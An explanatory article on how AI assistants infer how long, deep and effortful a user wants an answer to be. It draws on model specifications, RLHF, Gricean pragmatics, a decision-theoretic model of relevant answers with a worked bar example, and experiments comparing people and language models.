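# Inferring how long, deep and thorough an answer a user wants

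## What does it mean to infer how much answer someone wants?

People seldom tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude how long an answer they want. The assistant has to work out from the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and any other available information whether the person wants a sentence or several pages. This is a case of inferring implicit intent, which means estimating what a person wants but has not said. People solve the same problem whenever they talk, and the philosopher Paul Grice described their solution as a maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. An assistant also has to choose how much work to do before it answers.

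Suppose three people ask "Why does my test fail?" and attach the same code. A test here is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right result, and this one checks the date on an invoice. It passes on a laptop but fails on the company's server, because the server's clock runs on Coordinated Universal Time and the code takes the date from the clock of whichever machine it runs on.

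An engineer asks an assistant about a failing test at two in the morning. The test is blocking the release of a fix, and customers cannot pay until the fix goes out. The engineer needs the cause and a safe way past it, which takes two sentences and perhaps the line to change. The answer also has to be right, so the assistant should run the test with the changed line before replying if it can.

A student runs into the same failure in a programming course. The two-sentence answer for the engineer would make the test pass but teach the student very little. A better answer walks through the error message, points out that the two dates differ by one day, explains why code that reads a clock is awkward to test, and may leave the fix as an exercise. This answer takes a few hundred words, but the assistant needs only the code to write it.

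The third sender is a reviewer who wrote the test to audit a colleague's code and must now explain the failure in a report. The reviewer needs findings that other people can check: when the fault entered the code, which other functions read the clock, and whether any customer received a wrongly dated invoice. The assistant has to search the code's history and rerun the test under several time zones to find out. The answer might fill a page, or much less if the searches turn up nothing.

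The words and the fault are the same in all three cases, but each person will use the answer differently. A job title is only a rough guide to how they will use it. On a quiet afternoon, the engineer might well want the same explanation as the student.

### Length, depth and effort

*Length* is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that the user has to read. *Depth* is how far an answer goes into reasons, detail, exceptions and background, whatever its length. *Effort* is the reasoning, searching, checking and editing that the system does before and while it answers. *Response sizing* is choosing all three for a given reply.

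Length, depth and thoroughness can easily vary independently. The engineer's two sentences may rest on a dozen test runs. An assistant could also write six hundred words on why tests fail in general (missing files, wrong software versions, typing mistakes) without looking at the code, and that answer would be long and shallow and take almost no effort.

Some cases in the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, also separate length from depth. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) describes a user who asks for a list of every week between two dates about five months apart. The right answer is long but has no depth, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model balks at the tedium. Another user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. "Probably about 100" is short and plausible, but OpenAI marks it as a violation when it stands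 alone. OpenAI wants the number first and then the assumptions behind it, which make the answer a little longer but add the depth a reader needs to judge the estimate.

Effort is the hardest of the three for a user to see. Many models reason at length in hidden text before they reply, so a one-line answer may follow several minutes of work or none.

### Instructions, defaults and inferred preferences

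An assistant can choose the size of its answer in several ways. The user may give an explicit instruction ("in one sentence, why does my test fail?"), or the operator, the business that has built the assistant into its product, may set a limit for everyone. Without an instruction, the assistant can use a default, which is the size it produces when it has no other information. Or it can act on an *implicit preference*, which is something the user wants from the response but has not stated in the request. For that it needs *context*, which is everything available besides the literal request, including earlier turns, wording, setting, operator instructions and remembered conversations.

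A single answer is not enough to tell whether the assistant inferred how much the user wanted. If an engineer dealing with an outage gets two sentences, the assistant may have picked up on the outage, or it may be terse with everybody. To find out which, one has to ask the same question in different contexts and compare the answers.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" at good behaviour when nobody has specified a preference. It says implicit signals should be enough to change defaults of tone and style, but only an explicit instruction should change the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, so that they do not drift without the user noticing. The 2025 Spec put its rule on length among the "guidelines", which contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can override. A student on a course website could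 therefore get a longer explanation without asking for it.

OpenAI gives models defaults even for choices they could in theory derive from higher principles, such as whether to explain code in detail or just deliver something that runs. It argues that deriving the right choice every time is impractical and makes behaviour harder to predict. This unpredictability is a real drawback of inference, because users can't plan around an assistant that re-estimates the situation at every turn.

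A default suits a typical user, so it can be wrong for a particular one. OpenAI asks its models to assume, when instructions are ambiguous, that people have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". An answer averaged across the three senders of the test question might be half a page of moderately detailed explanation, which would slow the engineer down and leave the reviewer without evidence. Companies also set different defaults for different groups of customers. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, in October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise for people on its Free and Go plans and those not signed in, but didn't change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. Two people with the same need could therefore start from different lengths because they pay different amounts.

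### How models learn from preferences

A language model picks up these habits in training rather than having them programmed in directly. It first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to help anyone. Developers then adjust its behaviour, and the method that matters most for response sizing is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

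It begins with *preference data*. The developer takes a request, has a model write two or more responses, and asks a person which is better. (Another model can also do the judging.) Each record holds the request, the responses and the choice. Human judgements are slow and expensive, so the developer uses the records to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a score. In the usual formulation the scores have to account for the choices in the records. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to request x, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

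P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The reward model then replaces the raters. The assistant writes responses to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because training on the score alone leads the assistant to produce odd texts that the reward model overrates. Training therefore maximises roughly the average score minus that penalty.

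If x contains only the question and the code, it is the same for the engineer, the student and the reviewer, so the reward model has to give each candidate answer one score for all three. It can learn that their needs differ only if x includes the context and the rater took it into account. A rater can see at a glance which answer is longer, but has to read carefully to judge depth and often cannot tell how much checking went into either answer. Raters can therefore give longer answers more credit than their content deserves, a tendency known as length bias.

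Written policies influence this process through the people who apply them. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first version of the Spec, includes response length in model behaviour and says that researchers and AI trainers working on RLHF would use the Spec as guidelines. A sentence about length can therefore influence which answers trainers prefer, and many such preferences can shape the model. However, it is hard to change length without affecting other behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an attempt in June 2025 to improve the length of o4-mini's responses. The company withdrew the new version within a week because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags.

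### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the January 2026 document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, lists several things Claude should attend to in a request. The most basic is the person's *immediate desires*, the specific outcome they are asking for, read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" is literally asking for one word but may want several to choose from, so a one-word answer may be too short. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want the content rewritten.

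*Final goals* are the deeper objectives behind the immediate desire. A person who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. Pointing them out adds a sentence or two to the answer but no unrequested work. *Background desiderata* are implicit standards that a response should meet, including ones the user might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. Askell and colleagues give the example of staying in the programming language already in use. Preferences about length seem to be background desiderata too, since few people could say beforehand how many words they want, but many notice at once when an answer is too long.

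Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also observe that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but that this changes if the person has said they want to improve. The engineer and the student differ in whether they want to learn.

OpenAI has dealt with length more directly. Its 2024 list of default behaviours included "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", and the October 2025 version kept that heading and added detail. OpenAI wanted models to give detailed, educational answers, do laborious tasks without complaint, and produce finished work, such as a complete email, rather than fragments, all of which favour longer responses. It also gave reasons for shorter ones, since a model can only write so much in one message and redundant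 text wastes users' time and developers' money. A model should not repeat what it has already told the user. If one reply explained how to install a piece of software, the next should go straight to the code.

A companion rule, "Have conversational sense", called for longer answers on complicated topics, step-by-step advice and matters that need sensitivity, and shorter ones for chat, simple factual questions and brainstorming. Length also depended on the setting. In a voice conversation, someone who asks what to consider when planning a birthday party should get a brief overview and an offer of more, and OpenAI marked the full itemised list as a violation. But someone who asks aloud for the causes of the First World War "in detail" should get a detailed answer.

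These rules may no longer be in force. OpenAI published a revised Spec on October 29, 2026, which "retires most detailed style guidance", according to release notes collected by Releasebot. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. This brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic, which already preferred judgement to rules in most matters and accepted some loss of predictability in exchange. The shift may be modest, however, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found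 them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also objected that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

All of these documents describe targets, and models miss them fairly often. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering the text-only parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded all the responses, including its own. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. These figures combine every kind of behaviour, from safety to style, so a model could score well overall and still misjudge how long or detailed its answers should be. Guo and Wolfe also caution against taking the absolute levels too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such cases arise.

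Even a model that followed the guidance perfectly would have much left to decide. OpenAI's 2025 text lists reasons for longer and shorter answers but does not rank them, and its cues can conflict. When someone is bouncing ideas around about quantum mechanics, the topic favors a long answer, since OpenAI uses it as an example of a complicated one, but the style of conversation favors a short answer. "Why does my test fail?" is a simple factual question from the engineer and the start of an exploration from the student, so the assistant has to infer which it is before it can apply the rule. Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation, which works well when one reading is far likelier than the rest. It helps less when wrongly assuming the likelier reading would do more harm than wrongly assuming another. If the sender is probably the engineer but might be the reviewer, a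 two-sentence answer is the best guess, yet it could leave a false conclusion in someone's report.

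## How do people decide how much to say?

When people answer questions, they usually say about the right amount without agreeing on a length first. Researchers in pragmatics, the study of how people use context to convey and understand more than the literal meaning of their words, have tried since the 1960s to explain how people do this. Their theories are relevant to choosing the length of a response because, unlike advice such as "be thorough but efficient", they specify what an answer has to achieve.

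In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice proposed maxims that speakers follow when they cooperate in conversation. Two of them concern quantity, and warn against saying too little and saying too much. Grice illustrated both with a mechanic who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Similarly, if a colleague asks when a meeting starts, "some time in the afternoon" is too little and the full agenda is too much.

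Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, since one could object that extra information merely wastes time. He answered that it can also confuse people by raising side issues and leading them to look for a point the speaker never intended. If someone asks an assistant whether they can take a common painkiller with coffee, and it says yes but adds four paragraphs on stomach bleeding, they may conclude that the combination is dangerous.

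The maxims do not explain how to work out what an exchange requires. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (Warstadt, Agha and Franke, 2026) describes several attempts to do this. One was to rank statements by logical strength, so that a statement counts as more informative than another if the first entails the second. But "most of the students got an A" and "John got an A" do not entail each other, so logical strength cannot rank them, even though the first clearly tells a listener more about the exam.

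Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed *relevance theory* in the 1980s, proposed a trade-off instead. A remark is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's understanding of the world, and less relevant the more mental effort the hearer needs to process it. Suppose a traveller asks a station clerk for the next train to Leeds. "The 4:10, from platform 2" and the complete timetable both contain the answer, but the traveller has to hunt for it in the timetable. Someone planning a month of commuting might gain enough from the timetable to justify the effort of reading it. Relevance theory can explain why the same detail helps one person and burdens another. However, as Warstadt and colleagues object, it offers no clear way to measure either the benefit or the effort, so it cannot predict how much better one answer is than another.

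Other linguists begin with the *question under discussion*, the question the speakers are trying to settle at that moment. On the standard account, a remark is relevant if it rules out at least one possible answer. If the question is who is coming to dinner, "not Anna" is relevant because it rules out every guest list with Anna on it, while "I bought a lamp" is irrelevant because it rules out none. Nobody has to ask this question aloud. When the engineer asks why the test fails, the larger question is how to get the fix out tonight, while the reviewer's larger question is whether anyone can trust the dates on the invoices.

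The standard account has trouble with yes-or-no (polar) questions. In an example from Agha and Warstadt (2020), someone asks "Should we cancel the picnic?" and hears "If it rains." The reply leaves both yes and no open, so the account wrongly counts it as irrelevant. Relevance also seems to come in degrees. If someone asks whether a wedding will be outside, "it's cloudy" helps a little, a forecast of rain helps more, and news that it is already raining helps most.

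To measure these degrees, Warstadt and colleagues asked people how likely a "yes" was before and after they read a reply, how committed they were to each estimate, and how relevant they found the reply. The best predictor of the relevance ratings was the Bayes factor, which compares how likely the reply would be if the answer were yes with how likely it would be if the answer were no. Suppose someone asks whether a wedding will be outside and is told that rain is forecast. If forecasters predict rain before 80 percent of the weddings that end up indoors and 20 percent of those that stay outside, the forecast is four times as likely when the wedding will be indoors, so it is fairly strong evidence for "no".

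Some participants rated a reply as relevant even though it had not changed their estimate. One explanation is that the reply made them surer of it. Warstadt and colleagues imagine someone who has seen three apples from a barrel, two of them red, and uses them to guess how likely the next one is to be red. If a friend who has counted the whole barrel confirms the guess, the estimate stays the same but has much better evidence behind it. This helps to explain why people sometimes want depth after they have the answer. For example, the reviewer may already suspect the server's clock but still need the results of several test runs before writing it down as the cause.

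### Saying too little and saying too much

Listeners do not treat the two quantity maxims equally. *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* reviews an experiment in which people judged descriptions of objects. They found a description less than optimal when it fitted more than one object, such as "the cup" when there were two cups. They did not seem to infer anything extra from an unnecessary word, such as "blue" in "the blue cup" when there was only one cup. The experimenters concluded that people are "only moderately Gricean". In another experiment, adults and children also penalised missing and surplus words unequally.

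Listeners mind a missing word more than an extra one because a missing word may lead them to pick up the wrong cup, while an extra one delays them by only a fraction of a second. The experiments tested single adjectives, so they don't show that people hardly mind long answers. Four unnecessary paragraphs waste far more of a reader's time than one unnecessary adjective, and may hide the sentence that matters.

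A word that looks redundant may still be useful. Colour is easy to see, so "blue" can help someone find the only cup on a crowded table sooner. The speaker also may not know which objects the listener has noticed, and the extra word guards against a mix-up. *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* stops short of the "moderately Gricean" conclusion for a related reason, citing research that re-examines what counts as rational behaviour. If a person's purpose determines which words are useful, nobody can count the surplus words in an answer without knowing that purpose.

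### Answers that help someone decide

Decision theory can make "useful" precise. People often ask questions because they have a practical choice to make, which linguists call the questioner's *decision problem*. It consists of the questioner's options, their beliefs about the world, and how good each option would be in each possible situation. Information is valuable if the questioner can expect to choose better after hearing it, so a fact that would not change the choice has no value for that decision, however interesting it is. Running the failing test under six time zones is therefore worth little to an engineer who only has to decide whether to change one line, but it could change what the reviewer reports.

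This explains a result from a 1979 study by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who looked at telephone calls to liquor merchants. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) reports that callers first said either "I want to buy some bourbon" or "I've got $5 to spend", and then all asked "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (A fifth is a bottle of about 750 millilitres.) Merchants who had heard about the five dollars were significantly more likely to give a plain yes or no, since that was enough for the caller to know whether they could afford the bottle. Merchants who had heard only that the caller wanted bourbon gave the exact price more often.

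The exact price is an *overinformative answer*, which goes beyond what the literal question requires. The linguist Stevens studies a similar reply, in which the answerer guesses the goal behind a yes-or-no question and offers another way to achieve it. On this view, the question is one step in the questioner's unstated plan, and the answerer has to infer the plan from the question.

Hawkins and colleagues tested whether people make such inferences. They recruited 125 people for a guessing game in which four gates hid a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale. A questioner had to find one of the animals and could ask only one of four questions: "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?". An answerer, who knew where each animal was, then opened one gate.

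When the question was "dog?", most answerers showed the poodle, although the dalmatian was also correct. A questioner who wanted the dalmatian could have asked for it by name, but no question named the poodle, so one who asked "dog?" probably wanted the poodle. By the same reasoning, answerers showed the cat for "pet?" and the whale for "animal?". A model that inferred the questioner's goal in this way correlated with people's choices at 0.95, compared with 0.80 for a model that only answered the explicit question.

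Unlike an AI assistant, the players knew every question the other person could have asked. A user can phrase a request in countless ways, and may choose a wording out of habit. The questions someone could have asked but didn't are therefore weaker evidence outside the game.

### The Hawkins model

*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) combines goal inference with decision theory in a single model. The model belongs to the *rational speech act* framework, in which speakers choose their words by estimating how a listener will interpret them, and listeners infer from the words what the speaker meant. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) sets out the model's equations.

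The model begins with an imaginary respondent who answers yes or no truthfully and ignores the wider context. A questioner with a goal considers how this respondent would answer each possible question, and tends to ask the one whose answer would best help them choose. Someone who wants iced tea will therefore probably ask about iced tea, since they will then know whether they can have it.

A more thoughtful respondent then works backwards from the question to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

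P(goal | question) ∝ P(question | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A goal is more probable if people with that goal would often ask this question, and if the goal was common to begin with. The respondent can spread the probability over several goals instead of settling on one.

Finally, the respondent gives each possible answer a score:

U = (1 − β) × informativeness + β × expected usefulness − cost weight × cost

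Informativeness measures how close the answer brings the questioner's beliefs to the truth, whether or not they can use it. Expected usefulness measures how well the questioner can choose after hearing the answer, averaged over the goals the respondent thinks they might have. Cost grows as the answer says more. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between informativeness and expected usefulness. The higher an answer scores, the more often respondents give it.

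The standard example is a bar that serves only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A plain "no" answers the question, but most people would want to mention the iced coffee. Linglib, a library of linguistic theories written in a form that a computer can check, contains a simplified version of the model with enough numbers to work through the example.

It uses ratings of how happy people would be with each drink if they had wanted another. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone who wants iced tea values iced coffee at 5.7, soda at 3.6 and Chardonnay at 2.4. Leaving with nothing is worth 3.4. The bartender cannot be sure that the customer wants iced tea, so the simplified version gives that goal a probability of 5/8 and gives each of the other three drinks 1/8. Someone who really wants iced coffee values it at 9.5, someone who wants soda values iced coffee at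 4.0, and someone who wants Chardonnay values it at 2.5. The expected usefulness of mentioning iced coffee is therefore

(5 × 5.69 + 9.52 + 3.96 + 2.55) / 8 = 5.56

The simplified version measures informativeness as the logarithm of the probability the customer would give to the bar's true stock. Each of the three drinks may or may not be available, which makes eight possibilities. A plain "no" leaves all eight open, so the true one gets a probability of 1/8 and the logarithm is −2.08. Naming one drink leaves four open, which gives −1.39, and naming all three leaves one. Each drink the bartender names adds 1 to the cost, and both β and the cost weight are 0.96. The score for iced coffee is then 0.04 × (−1.39) + 0.96 × 5.56 − 0.96 × 1 = 4.32.

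| Answer | Informativeness | Expected usefulness | Cost | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, but we have iced coffee | −1.39 | 5.56 | 1 | 4.32 |
| No, but we have iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay | 0 | 7.13 | 3 | 3.97 |
| No | −2.08 | 3.40 | 0 | 3.18 |
| No, but we have soda | −1.39 | 4.24 | 1 | 3.05 |
| No, but we have Chardonnay | −1.39 | 3.31 | 1 | 2.17 |

Mentioning iced coffee is the best answer because its value to the customer far outweighs the extra words. Soda would please the customer only slightly more than nothing would, which isn't enough to justify the extra words, so a plain "no" is better than mentioning it.

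However, the simplified version ranks the full list too high, placing it second, ahead of a plain "no". According to the figures that Linglib quotes from the article, 62 percent of the published model's answers offer iced coffee alone, 22 percent are a plain "no" and 14 percent offer soda. The full list and Chardonnay each account for less than 1 percent. The published model compares more than thirty possible answers and derives the probability of each goal from its account of the questioner, while the simplified version uses 5/8 and 1/8 as rough stand-ins for those probabilities.

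Those stand-ins make a large difference to the list's score. If the bartender were certain the customer wanted iced tea, the score would fall from 3.97 to about 2.59, well below the score for "no", because iced coffee is the best substitute and naming soda and Chardonnay too would add nothing useful. The list does well in the table only because it covers the chance that the customer wants something else. Uncertainty about a person's goal can therefore be a good reason to say more, and an assistant that cannot tell whether the user is an engineer or a reviewer has some excuse for a longer answer.

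The value of β is harder to defend as a fact about people. Hawkins and colleagues fitted it separately to each set of human answers, and Linglib lists 0.96 for the iced-tea study but 0.29 for a similar study with different scenarios. A β of 0.96 describes respondents who care almost entirely about the questioner's decision, while 0.29 describes respondents who care mostly about conveying information. The project's public code includes another fitting run for the second study, which gave different values. The model can match both sets of answers, but it can't predict how people would balance these two concerns in a third setting without more data from that setting.

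### Tests with people

The human answers come from two experiments by Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*. In the first, 162 people each read four short scenarios from a set of thirty that included the bar scenario. Every scenario listed one good substitute for the thing requested, one similar but less useful item, and one unrelated item. Participants typed whatever reply they liked.

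About 52 percent of replies offered only the good substitute. Another 20 percent offered no alternative, 18 percent included the less useful item, and 10 percent listed everything. Almost nobody offered only the Chardonnay. The published Hawkins model gets the order of these answers right but slightly overestimates how selective people are, since they listed everything far more often than it predicts.

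The second experiment, with 130 recruits, was designed to separate usefulness from similarity, because earlier participants might simply have named whatever was most like iced tea, without thinking about the customer's goal. It placed the same question and the same list of items in two contexts. In one scenario from Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins's *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, a friend asks "Do you have a blanket?", and you have no blanket but could spare some bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag or a carpet. In one version the friend is having a sleepover, so the sleeping bag is the best substitute. In the other, someone needs to pack a large mirror for transport, so the bubble wrap is best. The pillow is the item most like a blanket in both versions.

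People changed their suggestions to suit the context, which similarity alone cannot explain, but they were less selective than in the first experiment. Only a third of the replies offered just the best substitute, and another third offered some other selection of the related items. Ten percent offered the item most similar to the one requested, 8 percent offered nothing and 3 percent listed everything. Many people evidently gave the questioner some choice but left out plainly useless items.

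The conditions may have encouraged short replies. Participants received 60 pence for about four minutes of work, and they had to type each item because the experimenters had disabled copying and pasting. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the effort of typing may be one reason people listed everything less often than language models did.

It is also unclear whether people consciously think about goals when they answer. In a separate study, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke showed 50 people replies like the bartender's and asked why the respondent had mentioned that particular item. In 43 percent of the explanations, people referred to what the questioner wanted or intended, and in 20 percent they named features that served the goal, such as being cold and free of alcohol. In 21 percent they mentioned only general similarity. The researchers call this mild support for the model, which seems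 right, because people explaining a reply afterwards may not describe the thinking that would have led them to give it.

Psychologists disagree about how much conversation in general depends on *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to other people. *At the heart of human communication* (Bambini and Lecce, 2025), the introduction to a collection that includes the Hawkins article, reports that the link between this ability and conversational skill varies with age, task and clinical group. In some studies of children between about three and nine, certain conversational skills seemed largely independent of theory of mind. A bartender may therefore mention iced coffee out of habit, because many customers have accepted it before, without calculating anyone's decision problem. The Hawkins model could still describe which answers people give, even if it does not describe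 how they arrive at them.

### Tests with language models

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models of the time, including GPT-3, first released in 2020. Most failed to pick out the useful item. With no example to follow, GPT-3 listed everything in 42 percent of its answers to the scenarios with two contexts, compared with 3 percent for people. It offered only the best substitute 6 percent of the time.

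When the researchers then showed GPT-3 one sample question with a good answer, it stopped listing everything and offered only the best substitute in 54 percent of cases, more often than people did. When they explained the reasoning behind a good answer but left out the answer itself, GPT-3 still listed everything 39 percent of the time. It could evidently identify which item suited the context, because a single example was enough to make it choose well, but without one it did not treat leaving things out as part of the task.

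These results are dated, but they show that a model can have the knowledge needed to give an answer of the right length and still give one that is too long. In the 2025 follow-up, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the thirty scenarios from the first experiment. They wanted to see whether a language model could supply the parts of the Hawkins model that researchers otherwise write by hand, such as the list of possible goals and the value of each drink.

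GPT-4o-mini did some of these tasks well. Its ratings of how well one item would replace another correlated with people's ratings at 0.92. It also estimated how likely someone with a given goal would be to ask the question. When a program combined those estimates with the ratings, the predicted answers matched people's about as closely as the original Hawkins model's did. The match was worse when GPT-4o-mini saw one worked example and did all the reasoning in a single reply. The researchers acknowledge that dividing the work into steps also gave the model more computation, which may explain some of the difference.

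Two findings complicate the case for goal inference. Removing the goals from one of the step-by-step versions changed its predictions only slightly, so GPT-4o-mini could come close to human answers without an explicit goal. When the researchers prompted it to list the questioner's possible goals, its suggestions were plausible but mostly limited to getting the requested item or something closely related. People suggested more varied goals, many of them social. A customer who asks for iced tea might be ordering for a friend or making conversation, and a respondent who never considers this will sometimes misjudge how much to say.

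GPT-4o-mini is far less capable than the assistants of late 2026, so its weaknesses are a poor guide to theirs. Current models may well pick the iced coffee every time, but even then they may not be as selective when the answer could run to a page and they have no list of options to choose from.

### From short answers to long ones

The theory explains which facts belong in a short answer much better than it explains how long an essay should be. In the bar, the respondent has three drinks to mention, so there are only eight combinations to compare. If a student asks why a test fails and there are twenty facts worth mentioning, there are more than a million combinations, not counting differences in order or wording.

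An assistant cannot compare every possible answer, so it has to consider a few candidates, which may not include one of the right size. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran into this problem even with short answers. When they asked GPT-4o-mini for fewer than ten possible replies, it was unlikely to produce a plain "no" or the full list, and many of the replies were variations on the same one. Asking for fifty covered every type of reply but took too much computation. They settled on ten and added the shortest and longest replies by hand.

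The parts of a long answer also depend on one another, whereas each drink is useful on its own. The student's explanation has to cover the two clocks, the different time zones and the resulting date, and without the time zones, the rest makes little sense. An assistant that added one fact at a time and stopped when the next didn't seem worth the extra length could stop before the explanation became useful. It might also misjudge background information, which is essential to a beginner but wastes an expert's time.

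The people in the experiments also had to type every word, which gave them a reason to be brief that had nothing to do with the questioner. An assistant can add a paragraph with almost no effort, and most of the work falls on the reader. That work does not rise evenly with length. A reader can skip a clearly labelled section in a second, but may have to read a whole paragraph to discover that it contains nothing new.

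The model also doesn't cover what happens after the answer. A customer who hears only "no" can ask what else the bar serves, so a short reply may do little harm if a follow-up is easy. The right length therefore depends partly on how much harm a wrong guess does and how much effort asking takes.

The hardest gap to fill is the value of the answer. Hawkins and colleagues could ask people to rate options, such as iced coffee as a substitute for iced tea, and did so with 453 people for one study and 130 for another. A student who wants to understand why clocks make code hard to test has no fixed set of options to rate, and may not know what a good explanation would contain until they have read one. Someone who asks for an essay on the causes of the First World War may have no particular decision in mind. Without some measure of what these users would gain from another page, an assistant cannot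 use the formula to decide when to stop.

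## Which cues in a conversation show the wanted length and depth?

An assistant can rarely measure what a user would gain from another page, but it can look for cues. The strength of a cue for a short answer depends on how much more common it is among people who want a short answer than among people who want a long one. If 30 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second mention an emergency when they ask "Why does my test fail?", an assistant that initially thought both equally likely should raise its estimate that the user wants a short answer to about 91 percent. "Thanks in advance" is probably equally common in both groups, so it shouldn't change the estimate.

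Few studies measure these frequencies directly. Most ask people which answers they liked or record how models behave, and the results can differ. Models may ignore a cue that would tell a careful reader a great deal, or react to cues that carry very little information.

### The type of task

The task is the easiest cue to find, since nearly every request includes some information about it. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), people compared a chatbot that answered immediately with one that held a conversation first. They found direct answers appropriate for factual questions, but longer conversations satisfied them more when there was more to discuss.

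In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) gave 26 people three tasks: planning a trip to Turkey, choosing a phone, and checking a claim about a detox diet. Each person used three versions of GPT-4.1, which differed only in their instructions. The lively version averaged 146 words per reply, the neutral one 115 and the methodical one 90. People trusted the lively version most for the trip, the neutral one for the phone and the methodical one for the diet.

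The diet result suggests that length shouldn't be treated as a measure of depth. People wanted evidence and caution on that task, yet they most trusted the version with the shortest replies. But the versions also differed in tone and structure, and only about nine people tried each version on each task, so length may have had little effect on their trust.

Small details can change how long an answer people want, even for the same type of task. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their choice when they were dining with friends, but not when they were dining alone. A second study found this benefit only when people knew little about their companion. The question "Where should I eat tonight?" doesn't show whether the user is dining with someone or how well they know that person.

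### The length of the user's message

A long, careful message may come from someone who has a complicated problem and is willing to read about it. A short one may come from someone who wants a quick reply, but also from someone who types slowly or doesn't know which details matter.

One tempting rule is to match the user's length. People do adapt to each other when they talk, which linguists call *communication accommodation*, and when their language becomes more alike, they call it *convergence*. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether this extends to length. They scored the similarity of two consecutive turns with a and b words as

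similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

One study scored how closely a reply's length matches that of the previous turn. A ten-word reply to a ten-word message scores 1, and a ninety-word reply scores 0.2. The study compared actual replies with replies taken at random from other conversations in the same collection. The actual replies matched significantly better in everyday dialogues written by learners of English, but not in film scripts or radio interviews.

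None of these conversations was spontaneous, so people may match length more in ordinary talk. The interviews are still the best comparison for an assistant, because most people who consult one are in the position of a host, who asks a short question and hopes a guest who knows more will talk for a while.

Blevins and colleagues then had sixteen open models continue the same conversations. In 62.5 percent of the comparisons, the models matched the previous turn's length significantly more closely than the people had, especially in the radio interviews. Models with instruction training, which prepares them to act as assistants, generally matched the previous turn less closely than models without it. The task was to continue a dialogue between two people, so the results don't show that an assistant would shorten its answer to a short question.

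Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. The models were the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the study did not measure length. In English, the models picked up users' common nouns about three times as strongly as users picked up the models'. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, but they may not adapt how much they write. *Mind the Style* (2026) reports that the average length of people's messages did not change with a chatbot's communication style, so an assistant has little reason to expect users to show what they want by writing more or less.

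Matching the length of an answer to the length of the message is a poor rule for questions, though it may work for small talk. "How do I get my deposit back from my landlord?" is one line, but a useful answer has to cover deadlines, evidence and what to do if the landlord refuses. Someone who pastes in a twenty-page contract and asks whether it renews automatically, on the other hand, probably wants one sentence and the clause number.

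### Vocabulary and expertise

A user's technical vocabulary suggests what they already know, and so which explanations they don't need. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), novices need short answers in plain language because too much information overwhelms them, while experts expect dense answers that begin with the conclusion and leave jargon unexplained. Since both groups might want a short answer, vocabulary is a better cue to depth than to length.

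Models' inferences can be cruder. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes preference data that models generated for imaginary users. The data favoured noticeably longer answers for an "AI professor", perhaps because the model associated professors with a desire for every detail. An assistant trained on such data may learn to give long answers to experts, who need them least.

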